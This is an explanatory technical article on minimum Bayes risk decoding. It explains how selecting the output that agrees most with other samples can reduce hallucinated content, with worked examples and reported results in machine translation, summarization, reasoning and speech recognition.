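# Minimum Bayes risk decoding as a way to reduce hallucinated content in generated text

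## Hallucinated content and the choice among possible outputs

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding is a way of choosing among a language model's possible outputs. The system generates many outputs for the same input, scores each one by its average similarity to the others, and returns the one with the highest score. Engineers first used the method to reduce word errors in speech recognition and later applied it to machine translation. Researchers have since studied it as a remedy for hallucinated content, meaning statements unsupported by the source document or, where there is no source, by the facts. They hope that invented content will differ from one output to the next, while supported content will recur.

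### From probabilities to text

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position it computes a score for every token, given the input and the text so far, and a function called softmax turns those scores into probabilities that sum to one. One entry in the vocabulary is an end symbol, and the text stops when that symbol comes up. The probability of a whole output y for an input x is the product of its token probabilities, end symbol included:

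P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Every factor is below one, so any particular long text has a tiny probability, however good it is. There are also too many possible texts for any program to list and compare. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, point out that a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more translations of twenty words or fewer than there are atoms in the observable universe. A decoding method gets one text from this distribution without listing them all.

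Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, which is fast but can miss more probable texts. Suppose a model gives "The" a probability of 0.6 as the opening word and "A" a probability of 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.3 after "The" and 0.9 after "A". Greedy decoding returns a text with probability 0.18 and misses one with probability 0.36. Beam search reduces this problem by keeping several partial texts at each step. With a beam of size n, it extends each of its n partial texts by every token in the vocabulary, keeps the n most probable results, and repeats until the most probable one ends with the end symbol. A beam of two would find the more probable text in the example. Beam search is still an approximation, because it can drop a text with an improbable opening before reaching its highly probable ending.

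Random sampling draws each token in proportion to its probability and appends it to the text until it draws the end symbol. It does not search for the best text. Over many repetitions, each text appears about as often as its probability implies, so Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, treat such samples as an unbiased picture of what a model has learned.

The temperature, T, controls how strongly sampling favors probable tokens. The system raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5, two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 move to about 0.94 and 0.06, and as T approaches zero sampling turns into greedy decoding. A temperature above one flattens the distribution and makes unlikely tokens more common. Zenn and Geiping (2026) note in *When are likely answers right?* that lowering the temperature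 makes unlikely tokens rarer without removing any. Truncation methods remove some tokens entirely. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose combined probability passes a threshold p, and epsilon sampling keeps every token whose probability exceeds a fixed cutoff.

### Kinds of hallucinated content

All of these procedures use only the model's probabilities, which come from training on text. Training makes the passages in the corpus more probable, and its objective has no term for whether they are true. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) states the consequence: "High probability therefore means typical, not correct." A fluent sentence can be highly probable even if it is false.

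The most conspicuous failures come from machine translation, where an output can be entirely unrelated to its source. *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021) describes a German sentence about the need for rigorous inspections whose English translation began "blood alone moves the wheel of history". The paper calls this a detached hallucination. In an oscillatory hallucination, the output also repeats itself. For example, a sentence about the production of 30 million pizzas became a string of near-identical phrases about the United States.

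Hallucinated translations vary in how far they depart from the source. *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (Guerreiro, Voita and Martins, 2022) gives an example in which a complaint about ticket prices in Stockholm was translated as a sentence about a hotel in the centre of Stockholm, keeping only the city. Such outputs are rare, and earlier studies had put their rate in unselected translations at between 0.2% and 2%. Guerreiro and colleagues had professional translators examine 3,415 translations, selected largely because automatic detectors ranked them as suspect, and the translators found 294 hallucinations, about 9%.

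Errors in summaries are harder to notice. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) discuss a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, who had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. One system's summary described his rival Sadiq Khan as a "former London mayor". Khan's name and the office both appear in the article, but the summary combines them into a claim that misrepresents the article. Maynez and colleagues call this an intrinsic hallucination, a category that includes outright contradictions of the source. Another summary called the candidate "Nigel" Goldsmith, which is an extrinsic hallucination because it adds a first name that appears nowhere in the article.

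A third summary of the same article dated the election to 2016, which is correct but not stated in the article. Cases like this require a distinction between faithfulness, which is agreement with the given source, and factuality, which is agreement with the world. The date is factual but not faithful. The reverse happens when a summary accurately repeats a mistake in its source. When a user asks a question without supplying a document, only factuality applies, so a wrong birth date in the answer cannot be caught by comparing it with a source text.

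The two standards gave different counts when Maynez and colleagues had annotators read four systems' one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. Depending on the system, between 73.1% and 79.3% of the summaries contained at least one word that all three annotators marked as hallucinated. For the best system, 26.9% of summaries were faithful and another 7.8% were unfaithful but true. These rates don't show how often current models hallucinate, and they partly reflect the dataset. The systems had learned to imitate the journalists' own summaries, 76.9% of which contained hallucinated words by the same measure because journalists add background knowledge.

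The summarization figures also can't be compared directly with those for translation. Guerreiro and colleagues exclude mistranslated names from their count because they consider a wrong name a failed attempt to translate the source, not a departure from it. Maynez and colleagues count a wrong name in a summary as a hallucination. Much of the gap between 2% and 75% comes from differences in definitions and tasks.

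### Why the most probable output can be a bad one

If probability tracked quality, searching more thoroughly for probable outputs would produce better ones. Stahlberg and Byrne tested this by building a search that is guaranteed to find the mode, the single most probable output. A text's probability can only fall as the text grows, so the search can abandon any partial translation once its probability drops below that of the most probable complete translation found so far.

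Stahlberg and Byrne ran exact search, which finds a model's most probable output (the mode), on 2,169 English sentences with a model that translated into German. For 51.8% of the sentences, the mode was the empty string. BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation, was 30.3 with a beam of size ten and 2.1 with exact search. Beam search produced usable output because it missed the mode on 57.7% of the sentences.

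Stahlberg and Byrne took this as evidence of a serious fault in the models. Eikema and Aziz attributed much of the problem to the rule of returning the mode. They drw 1,000 random samples per input from their own translation models. On sentences held out from the training data, the empty string appeared at least once for between 7.2% and 29.1% of inputs, depending on the language pair. For inputs where it appeared, in these or other test sentences, it made up about 1.2 of the 1,000 samples. An output that rare can be the mode only because the remaining probability is spread over so many other outputs. On the held-out sentences, the 1,000 samples together covered between 16.4% and 57.8% of the total probability on average. On text from an unfamiliar domain, samples from the Nepali and Sinhala models covered less than 1%. No single translation was much more probable than the rest, though many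 were similar.

*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) works through how rare bad training examples can make a bad output the mode of a perfectly trained model. If a sentence has 20 equally good translations, and one of ten fixed bad outputs replaces the correct text in a fraction ε of the training examples, the model gives each good translation a probability of (1 − ε)/20 and each bad output ε/10. A good translation remains the mode as long as ε is below one third. But if the abstract of a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good versions, a bad output becomes the mode once ε exceeds roughly 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰. Contamination of one example in a trillion is far above that threshold, yet someone sampling from the model would almost never see a bad output.

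On this account, the problem grows with the number of acceptable answers, and better training does not remove it. Yoshida and colleagues also ran exact search on larger models. For LLaMA-7B, a general-purpose language model, the mode, or most probable output, was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts. It was empty for 16% with Alpaca and 7.7% with Guanaco, two versions tuned to follow instructions.

The same researchers nonetheless defend searching for probable outputs. When they fixed the length of a translation in advance, the most probable text of that length was nearly always fluent if the length was sufficient. They also construct a case in which sampling does worse. If each word of a 100-word story has a one in ten chance of being misspelled, a typical sample contains about ten misspellings, while the most probable story contains none. Low temperatures and truncation exist largely to deal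 with such noise.

Empty outputs are an extreme symptom, and they differ from factual errors in fluent answers, such as a wrong date. Zenn and Geiping tested correctness directly, using eight decoding methods and six benchmarks on Qwen and Olmo models. Answers with higher probability were usually more likely to be correct when compared across different questions in a benchmark. They found no consistent relation between probability and correctness among repeated answers to the same question, and changing a method's settings to produce more probable answers did not reliably improve accuracy. Probability was therefore least informative for the choice a decoding method has to make, which is among answers to the same question.

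Very low probability is still a warning sign. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) reports that extremely improbable answers tend to be wrong, and recommends filtering out answers below a minimum probability rather than maximising probability. Guerreiro and colleagues likewise found that average log-probability per token was the best of the hallucination detectors that need no human reference translation. Their test compared translations of different sentences, so it fits the pattern that Zenn and Geiping describe.

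### From speech recognition to language models

MBR decoding looks for the output that is likely to be closest to the right answer, rather than the most probable output. The idea took hold in speech recognition because recognisers returned the most probable transcript of the whole utterance, while evaluators counted wrong words. Stolcke, Konig and Weintraub (1997) showed in *Explicit Word Error Minimization in N-best List Rescoring* that the most probable transcript may not have the fewest expected word errors.

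The most probable output can differ from the one with the fewest expected errors. Suppose a speech recogniser gives transcript A a probability of 0.4 and transcripts B and C 0.3 each. B and C differ from each other by one word, and A differs from both by three. Returning A gives 1.8 wrong words on average (0.6 × 3). Returning B gives 1.5 (0.4 × 3 + 0.3 × 1), so B is the better choice.

Goel and Byrne (2000), in *Minimum Bayes-risk automatic speech recognition*, addressed the problem under the method's current name, in which "risk" means expected loss. Goel, Kumar and Byrne (2004), in *Segmental Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding for Automatic Speech Recognition*, measured loss by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one transcript into another. They also separated the transcripts that the system may return from those used as evidence about what the speaker said. Kumar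 and Byrne (2004), in *Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding for Statistical Machine Translation*, applied the method to translation, with losses that reflect translation quality.

Work on text generation uses slightly different terms for the same parts. The outputs the system may return are called candidates. The outputs used as evidence are called pseudo-references because they stand in for the human-written references an evaluator would normally use. A utility function scores a candidate against a reference, usually by similarity, and high utility corresponds to low loss. The pool is all the outputs drawn for one input, and the same outputs often serve as both candidates and pseudo-references.

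Eikema and Aziz (2021), in *Sampling-Based Approximations to Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, recount that for years most systems took the whole pool from the list of texts that beam search had kept. Such a list overrepresents the most probable texts, including any oddities they have. In their 2020 paper, Eikema and Aziz instead used 30 random samples, with METEOR, a word-matching score, as the utility function. Averaged over six translation directions on the test sets, MBR decoding scored 28.8 METEOR points, beam search 28.6 and a single random sample 22.4. MBR decoding scored clearly higher than beam search from English into Nepali (34.9 against 31.3) but lower from German into English (37.3 against 39.4). Since METEOR was both the utility function and the evaluation metric, the comparison probably favors MBR decoding somewhat. An oracle that picked the best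 of the 30 samples by comparing them with the human translation would have scored 32.0, so the pools contained better translations than the ones MBR decoding chose.

Researchers have since applied minimum Bayes risk decoding to large language models, where the candidate outputs may be summaries or answers to questions. In these tasks, the hallucination to avoid is more often a single wrong detail than an output that is empty or unrelated to the source.

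## The selection rule and why an isolated invention loses

Suppose an editor needs a headline for an article and could see every headline that competent journalists would write for it, along with how often each would come up. A sensible choice would be the candidate that resembles those headlines most on average. MBR decoding approximates this choice with the same rule, but it compares each candidate with other outputs of the model because the journalists' headlines don't exist.

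### From human references to a pool of samples

Let P_human(r | x) be the probability that a competent person, given the input x, would write the reference r. The expected utility of a candidate h is its utility against every possible reference, weighted by how probable that reference is:

U(h) = sum over all r of P_human(r | x) × u(h, r)

The ideal output is the text h with the highest U(h). Kumar and Byrne defined the method this way for translation, averaging over a distribution that describes translations of human quality. No program can carry out this calculation, because nobody knows P_human, the sum has far too many terms, and there are too many texts to try as h. Practical systems therefore use substitutes for the distribution, the full sum, and the set of all possible texts.

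The method uses the model's own distribution in place of the human one. In *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026) state that the method assumes the model's distribution adequately approximates the true one. For hallucinated content, this replacement matters more than the other two, because a high score then means agreement with what the model tends to write, which may be false. Drawing more samples doesn't fix this. In *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) derive an upper limit on the utility lost, and one term in it, the distance between the model's distribution and the human one, stays the same at any sample size.

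A random sample takes the place of the sum over all texts. The system draws n outputs, r₁ to rₙ, and computes a plain average:

Û(h) = (1/n) × [u(h, r₁) + u(h, r₂) + … + u(h, rₙ)]

The formula no longer includes the model's probabilities, but they still affect the result because more probable texts are sampled more often. In a small sample, a text's share can be far from its probability. *Model-Based Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Text Generation* (Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with five sampled translations. "But telling the truth is not a crime" appears twice, and so does a version that opens with "However". The two carry equal weight, although the model gives the first a probability of 0.3 and the second only 0.1. The paper's variant weights each distinct sample by its model probability. The standard version relies on the counts, so duplicates should stay in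 the pool.

Finally, the method searches a list of candidates instead of all possible texts. It can only return one of these candidates, so if they all contain errors, the output will too. The same texts usually serve as both candidates and pseudo-references, but Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023) argue in *It's MBR All the Way Down* that separate sets are often better, because pseudo-references should represent the whole distribution, including poor outputs, while candidates should all be good. In *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization Using Minimum Bayes Risk* (2026), Soetedjo's group uses separate sets of 16 candidates and 64 pseudo-references.

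### The procedure

One run of MBR decoding goes as follows:

1. Draw n outputs from the model for the input x and keep them all as pseudo-references, duplicates included.
2. Assemble the candidates, which may be the same outputs or a separate set.
3. Compute u(h, r) for every candidate h and every pseudo-reference r.
4. Average the utilities of each candidate.
5. Return the candidate with the highest average.

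*Efficient Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding using Low-Rank Matrix Completion Algorithms* (Trabelsi, Vilar and colleagues, 2024) describes the utilities as a matrix with one row per candidate and one column per pseudo-reference. The selected output is the candidate whose row has the highest average. If the same n outputs fill both roles, the matrix has n² entries, so a slow utility function makes the whole method slow. The diagonal entries then compare each output with itself. Only some versions of the formula include them, but the ranking is the same either way as long as every output has the same utility against itself.

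The model uses the source document to generate outputs, but scoring only compares those outputs with one another. The procedure can therefore remove unsupported content only if that content makes an output less similar to the rest of the pool.

### Five headlines

A small pool shows when that happens. Suppose a news report describes a warehouse fire in Leeds that injured three workers, and a model produces five headlines for it:

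- A: "fire at Leeds warehouse injures three workers"
- B: "three workers injured in Leeds warehouse fire"
- C: "warehouse fire in Leeds injures three"
- D: "fire at Leeds warehouse injures thirty workers"
- E: "police search for missing hiker"

D gets the number wrong, and E is unrelated to the report. The utility function here is word-overlap F1, twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the two texts. A and B have seven words each and share five (fire, Leeds, warehouse, three and workers), so their utility is 10/14, or 0.714. The table gives the utility of every pair except self-comparisons.

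| Candidate | vs A | vs B | vs C | vs D | vs E | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.714 | 0.769 | 0.857 | 0 | 0.585 |
| B | 0.714 | – | 0.769 | 0.571 | 0 | 0.514 |
| C | 0.769 | 0.769 | – | 0.615 | 0 | 0.538 |
| D | 0.857 | 0.571 | 0.615 | – | 0 | 0.511 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

Headline A wins. Headline E scores zero because it shares no word with any other headline. Müller and Sennrich (2021) had this case in mind when they proposed the method for hallucinated translations in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*. They regarded a hallucination as an output that may be quite probable but is unlike the other probable outputs, so they expected it to lose even when it is in the pool.

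D, in fourth place, is more worrying because it trails B, which is entirely correct, by only 0.003. D benefits from repeating A almost word for word, while B loses points for harmless choices such as "injured" instead of "injures". Word overlap gives the number of casualties no more weight than the word "at". Without C in the pool, D would beat B by 0.476 to 0.429, though A would still win with 0.524. A utility function that penalizes wrong numbers more heavily would put D further behind.

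An invention can also win if the model repeats it. If the pool held eight outputs, four of them identical copies of the hiker headline and the other four the headlines about the fire, the hiker headline would win with a score of 0.429, against 0.334 for A. Each copy would match the other three perfectly, while the headlines about the fire differ in wording and match one another only in part.

### When a group of supported outputs wins

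The outcome depends on how many outputs contain the invention and on how closely those outputs resemble one another. A model with two groups makes this exact. Let supported outputs make up a share p of the pool and hallucinated outputs a share q. Two supported outputs have an average utility of a against each other, two hallucinated outputs have b, and a supported and a hallucinated output have c. With a large pool, so that self-comparison hardly matters, the expected utilities are:

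supported output: p × a + q × c

hallucinated output: q × b + p × c

Subtracting p × c and q × c from both sides shows that supported outputs score higher when

p(a − c) > q(b − c)

Each side is a group's share multiplied by its cohesion, which is how much more its members resemble one another than they resemble the other group.

Hallucinated outputs can lose under this condition even when they are the majority. Suppose 40% of outputs are supported and agree closely, while the other 60% each invent something different. With p = 0.4, q = 0.6, a = 0.8, b = 0.3 and c = 0.2, supported outputs score 0.44 and hallucinated ones 0.26. At these similarities, supported outputs win whenever they make up more than one seventh of the pool.

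A minority of hallucinated outputs can also win. Suppose the model states the truth in many different wordings, but 40% of its outputs repeat one false sentence almost verbatim. With p = 0.6, q = 0.4, a = 0.55, b = 0.95 and c = 0.3, supported outputs score 0.45 and hallucinated ones 0.56. With the same a, b and c, the supported group would need more than 72% of the pool to win. The formula does not rule out such repetition, and experiments are needed to measure how often it happens.

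A third case, probably the most common in current summaries and answers, is an error in one detail. Outputs with the right number and outputs with the wrong one vary in wording to about the same degree, so a and b are roughly equal and the larger group has the higher average. But the lead is only (p − q)(a − c), and c is nearly as large as a because the two versions share almost everything else. If 80% of outputs have the right number, with a = b = 0.75 and c = 0.70, the lead is 0.03. In the headline example, A and B are both correct but differ by 0.071 only because of their wording. A wrong output in typical wording can therefore outrank correct outputs in less typical wording, and will sometimes rank first.

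Bertsch and colleagues relate the average utility to kernel density estimation, a statistical method for estimating how densely data points cluster around a location. On this interpretation, MBR decoding searches for the densest region of the output space, which may not contain the single most probable text.

Real pools don't always divide so neatly, and a candidate that falls between two groups can beat both. If two groups of equal size have an internal utility of 0.7 and a cross-utility of 0.2, a member of either group scores 0.45, but a blend with a utility of 0.5 against every output scores 0.5 and wins. *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli, 2025) gives an example involving a customer whose router kept losing its connection. The prompt told the model to choose between giving repair steps and writing an email requesting a replacement.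 Most candidates did so, but MBR decoding chose a reply that mixed some repair steps with a line to send to the shop.

To measure how common the problem is, Eikema and colleagues built 3,000 pools whose outputs differed in format, emotion or conversational purpose. They then checked how often MBR decoding's choice from the whole pool was also its choice from that output's group alone. The two choices matched in 36% of cases with BERTScore as the utility function and 48% with BLEURT. Both measures use neural networks to score similarity. The results show that the rule often fails to pick the best representative of any one group, but they aren't rates of factual error, because the groups differed in style and not in truth. For a factual question, a blend might be a fair statement that the answer is uncertain, or it might combine details that don't belong together.

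### Exact matches and majority voting

The strictest utility function gives 1 if two outputs are identical and 0 otherwise. The expected utility of a candidate is then the probability of drawing that exact text, so MBR decoding chooses the most probable output. The approach it was meant to improve on is therefore a special case of it. Kumar and Byrne called the corresponding loss function very harsh, because a good translation that differs from the reference incurs the same penalty as a poor one. No two of the five headlines are identical, so all five score zero and this utility function can't distinguish between them.

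Exact matching works when outputs can be identical, as short answers can. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had models write out their reasoning before giving a final answer. They drew 40 outputs per question, ignored the reasoning, and returned the most frequent final answer. Bertsch and colleagues later showed that this method, called self-consistency, is MBR decoding with a utility of 1 when two final answers match and 0 when they don't.

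Exact matching sets a and b to 1 and c to 0, which reduces the two-group condition to p > q. Each distinct wrong answer forms its own group, so the right answer needs a larger share than any single wrong answer, but not a majority. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right only 30% of the time, where voting still recovers the right answer if the wrong ones are diverse. Seven wrong answers with 10% each would all lose, but one wrong answer with 35% would win, and drawing more samples would only make that result more certain.

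Wang and colleagues hypothesized that faulty lines of reasoning are less likely than sound ones to reach the same answer. Their results fit that hypothesis. With PaLM-540B, a large Google model, accuracy on grade-school math problems rose from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4% with voting. On a test of commonsense questions, it rose only from 79.0% to 80.7%. Weighting each vote by the output's probability, adjusted for length, gave 74.1% on the math problems, almost the same as plain counting. Wang and colleagues found that the model assigned similar probabilities to all of its solutions, so the weights made little difference.

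Extracting an answer also removes the variation in wording that nearly let D outscore B. If a program reads only the number of injured people from the five headlines, "three" gets three votes and "thirty" gets one. But it is hard to know in advance which detail to extract. A summary or a biography contains dozens of claims and no final answer, and two good ones will rarely match exactly. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (Oh and Lee, 2025) reports that methods that extend the vote to long responses have tended to lose accuracy on short ones.

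One way to vote on longer text is to use a graded utility function. Bertsch and colleagues point out that MBR decoding then has the same form as range voting, where every voter scores every candidate and the highest average wins. Another way is to group outputs by meaning. Ahmed and Elafifi (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, converted each output into a vector representing its meaning, clustered the vectors, and returned the most central output in the largest cluster. They describe such methods as a form of MBR decoding.

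Ahmed and Elafifi tested the method on three small models with up to 64 samples per prompt. On 50 math problems, it raised accuracy by 10 to 29 percentage points, depending on the model. On open-ended prompts, it added at most 0.30 points on a ten-point quality scale. An AI judge scored overall quality rather than hallucinated content, so this small gain doesn't directly measure how many false claims remained. Nearly all the answers to a typical open-ended prompt fell into a single cluster, and selection can't help when the samples all say much the same thing. A coarse measure of meaning could also place a true paragraph and a copy with one wrong date in the same cluster.

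### Why rare true details disappear

Scoring by agreement penalizes an isolated detail whether it is true or false. Suppose the Leeds fire happened on a Tuesday and the model adds a sixth headline, F, "fire at Leeds warehouse injures three workers Tuesday". F is A plus one correct word. In the enlarged pool, A scores 0.655 and F scores 0.623, because no other headline mentions the day. If the model had written "Friday" instead, F would have scored the same.

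With word-overlap F1, adding a detail raises a candidate's score only if a large enough share of the pseudo-references contain it. Suppose a candidate has m words, each pseudo-reference has n words, and they share k, which gives an F1 of 2k/(m + n). If we add one word that appears in a share s of the pseudo-references, the new average is 2(k + s)/(m + n + 1). This is higher than the old score only if s is greater than k/(m + n), which is half the original F1. At an F1 of 0.7, a word has to appear in more than 35% of the pseudo-references. Adding a true detail found in one sample out of five therefore lowers the score, while adding a false one found in two out of five raises it. The threshold rises as the outputs become more alike, so an unusual fact is more likely to lower the score when the samples largely agree. These figures will shift somewhat if the pseudo-references vary in length and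 overlap.

Müller and Sennrich found a related effect in translation. MBR decoding used common words more often and rare words less often than the training data did, though the distortion was smaller than with beam search. They attributed the distortion to their utility functions, which measured surface similarity. The model seldom samples a rare word, so an output that contains one has less in common with the other samples. Random samples matched the training data's word frequencies better but were the worst translations overall.

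Selecting one whole output also discards the true details in every other candidate and keeps any errors in the winner. Thirukovalluru, Huang and Dhingra (2024), in *Atomic Self-Consistency for Better Long Form Generations*, compared selection with merging. They drew 50 answers to each question, split them into sentences, and grouped sentences with the same meaning. One system returned the answer whose sentences belonged to the most common groups, a selection by consensus much like MBR decoding. The other discarded the rare groups and had the model write a new answer from the common ones.

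The first test used ambiguous questions that need several facts to answer fully. With ChatGPT, an average single answer contained 37.1% of the expected short answers, the selected answer 39.1% and the merged answer 44.1%. On explanatory questions from Reddit, an average answer covered 18.7% of the reference claims, the selected answer only 17.4% and the merged answer 21.4%. With Llama 2, the selected answer did better than an average one in both tests, and the merged answer did better than the selected one. Some of the advantage of merging probably comes from length, since longer answers have more room for correct facts. In the first test, the merged ChatGPT answers averaged 101 words and the selected ones 65.

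Merging still drops a fact that too few samples mention, but the threshold is explicit. Ghosh, Warraich and colleagues (2025), in *Sample, Align, Synthesize*, built answers from pieces of five sampled responses and kept a piece only if it appeared in at least a chosen share of them. Raising that share removes more isolated claims, both true and false. When they tested the method on biographies, they reported the number of true claims as well as the proportion that were true, because a system can reach a high proportion by stating very little.

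## Results on detached translations and noisy speech

MBR decoding should help most with detached outputs, as long as the hallucinated content differs from one output to the next. Müller and Sennrich tested this on translation in 2021. Later experiments cover translation with language models and speech recognition, but few of them count hallucinations directly.

### Medical sentences in unfamiliar text

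Training a translation model on one kind of text and testing it on another is a reliable way to make it invent content. Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019), in *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, built a German–English benchmark in which a model learns only from medical documents and then translates software texts, laws, the Koran and film subtitles. Their model turned a German sentence meaning "But be subtle about it" into "Pharmacokinetic parameters are not significantly affected in patients with renal impairment". One of the researchers judged 100 translations from each domain. Translations that were at least partly fluent but did not convey the source made up 2% of the medical sample and an average of 35% of the samples from the other four domains.

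Beam search produces more hallucinations as the beam gets wider. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, used the same data and found hallucinations in 27% of out-of-domain translations with a beam of one, 33% with a beam of four and 39% with a beam of fifty. They also found that the model gave correct translations clearly higher probability than random medical sentences of the same length only for the first few words. After that, the two were about equally probable. A wide beam is more likely to keep a medical sentence past those first words, and the sentence can then finish with the highest score.

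Müller and Sennrich trained a new model on the medical text and compared MBR decoding with beam search using a beam size of five. For MBR decoding, they drew 100 random samples per sentence. The utility function was chrF, which measures how many strings of one to six characters two texts share. MBR decoding produced fewer hallucinations than either beam search or a single random sample. Hallucinations among the samples also had lower average utility than other outputs, as the two-group condition predicts when hallucinations differ from one another.

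Their definition of a hallucination was much narrower than the one human judges had used. They counted a translation only if it scored below 0.01 out of 1 against the human translation, on a version of chrF that gives extra weight to recall. Wang and Sennrich give an example in which a model translated a sentence meaning "We found him." as "Do not pass it." The two English sentences share only three letters and a full stop, yet they score about 0.06 by the standard formula. Most fluent but invented translations would therefore not be counted. The experiment supports the claim that MBR decoding removes extreme failures, but it doesn't show how much of the 35% would disappear.

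Overall quality improved less consistently. MBR decoding scored higher than beam search in two of the four unfamiliar domains. Müller and Sennrich tested several language pairs on held-out sentences from the same sources as the training data. There, MBR decoding came closer to beam search as the number of samples grew but did not overtake it, even though the evaluation metric was also the utility function, which should have favored MBR decoding. The method has less room to improve familiar text, since only 1% or 2% of translations were hallucinated to begin with, and it still has its own biases in length and word choice.

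### Copied sentences

Müller and Sennrich also studied a failure in which the model repeats the source sentence instead of translating it. They replaced between 0.1% and 50% of the translations in the training data with copies of the source. When about 10% of the examples were copies, beam search returned copies for around half of the test sentences and MBR decoding for fewer than 10%. With between 5% and 25% copies, MBR decoding had much higher overall quality, scoring more than 10 BLEU points higher from Arabic into German. With few copies, the two methods performed about equally.

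A copy of the source sentence, like the rare bad training examples that Yoshida and colleagues studied, can be the most probable output even when the model produces it only one time in ten. Copies are a harder test for MBR decoding than detached translations because they match one another perfectly. Suppose copies make up 10% of the pool and share nothing with the translations, which is nearly true when the two languages use different alphabets. Each copy has an expected utility of 0.1. A typical translation has 0.9 times its average similarity to the other translations, so it scores higher than a copy if that similarity is above 0.11. The translations need an average similarity above 0.33 if copies make up 25% of the pool, and at 50% they can at best tie.

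Müller and Sennrich acknowledge that the test is artificial, because engineers can easily delete copied sentences before training.

### Language models as translators

The models in the experiments above were small and trained only to translate. Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*, tested MBR decoding on ALMA-7B-R, a translator built on the language model Llama 2. They translated about 473,000 English news sentences into each of five languages and used an automatic detector to find translations whose meaning was far from the source. The detector flagged 2,997 translations, with rates ranging from 0.01% for German to 0.46% for Chinese. Native speakers confirmed severe errors in 87% of the flagged German translations and 97% of the flagged Chinese ones.

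For each flagged sentence, Tang and colleagues drew 40 new samples and applied MBR decoding. Averaged over the five languages, the best sampling settings brought between 97.1% and 98.2% of the translations below the detector's threshold, depending on the utility function. Icelandic had the lowest rates, between 92.3% and 95.4%. Choosing the sample closest in meaning to the source did slightly better, averaging up to 99.6%.

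These rates probably overstate what selection by agreement contributes. Between 58% and 86% of the hallucinations in a matching test set were repetitive loops, and a model that gets stuck in a loop once may not on the next attempt. Tang and colleagues did not report how often a single new sample would have removed the hallucination, so resampling alone might account for much of the improvement. They also applied MBR decoding only to sentences that had already produced hallucinations, so the results don't show whether it would introduce hallucinations into the other 99.9%.

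Newer translators also fail in ways other than loops and wholly unrelated sentences. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026) reports that language models often write more than the source contains, and that such an output may be only partly detached. MBR decoding then has a weaker signal for rejecting the output, because the rest of it can still match the pseudo-references. Suppose a ten-word translation shares seven words with a typical ten-word pseudo-reference, which gives a word-overlap F1 of 0.70. Adding five invented words lowers the score to 0.56. The longer version scores below the original, but above a correct ten-word translation in less common wording that shares only five words with the pseudo-reference and scores 0.50.

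Completely unrelated translations still occur in languages with little training data. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) found that hallucinations were common when language models translated Dinka and Kanuri, two African languages, into English. Some outputs were irrelevant, some stayed on topic without translating the sentence, and others added content to a real translation. Many had religious themes. If a model can hardly translate a language, the candidate pool may contain no good translation to choose. Hallucinations that share a theme may also resemble each other more than random medical sentences do.

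### Speech recognition

Speech should suit the method better than translation, because a recording has essentially one correct transcript and accurate outputs will be almost identical. In *Re-evaluating Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Automated Speech Recognition Tasks*, Jinnai (2025, revised 2026) tested this mainly on Whisper, OpenAI's family of speech recognition models, using BLEU as the utility function. The main measure was word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript.

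The table shows word error rates on 2,620 clips from LibriSpeech, a collection of English speech read aloud. The beam search column gives the best result from beam sizes of one, five and twenty.

| Model | Beam search | MBR, 4 samples | MBR, 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper small | 6.7% | 5.4% | 4.9% |
| Whisper medium | 5.9% | 4.4% | 4.0% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 3.6% | 3.1% | 2.9% |
| Distil-Whisper large-v3.5 | 3.8% | 3.5% | 3.3% |
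| S2T small | 4.2% | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| SeamlessM4T v2 large | 3.5% | 4.0% | 3.4% |

With the Whisper models, four samples were enough to beat beam search and gave most of the improvement. The other two models, S2T and SeamlessM4T, did worse than beam search with four samples and needed 64 to match or slightly beat it. Whisper large-v3 also improved in all seven other languages that Jinnai tested. For Arabic, the error rate fell from 30.5% to 25.9%.

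MBR decoding kept its advantage in noise, but the advantage was proportionally smaller when the noise was extreme. On 1,000 LibriSpeech clips with noise as loud as the speech, it lowered Whisper large-v3's error rate from 8.1% to 5.7%, or by about 30%. With noise 100 times as powerful as the speech, the rate fell from 59.0% to 53.0%, or by about 10%. Even without noise, MBR decoding often did not select the best candidate. An oracle choosing from the same 64 samples would have had an error rate of 1.3%, compared with 3.3% for MBR decoding and 4.2% for beam search.

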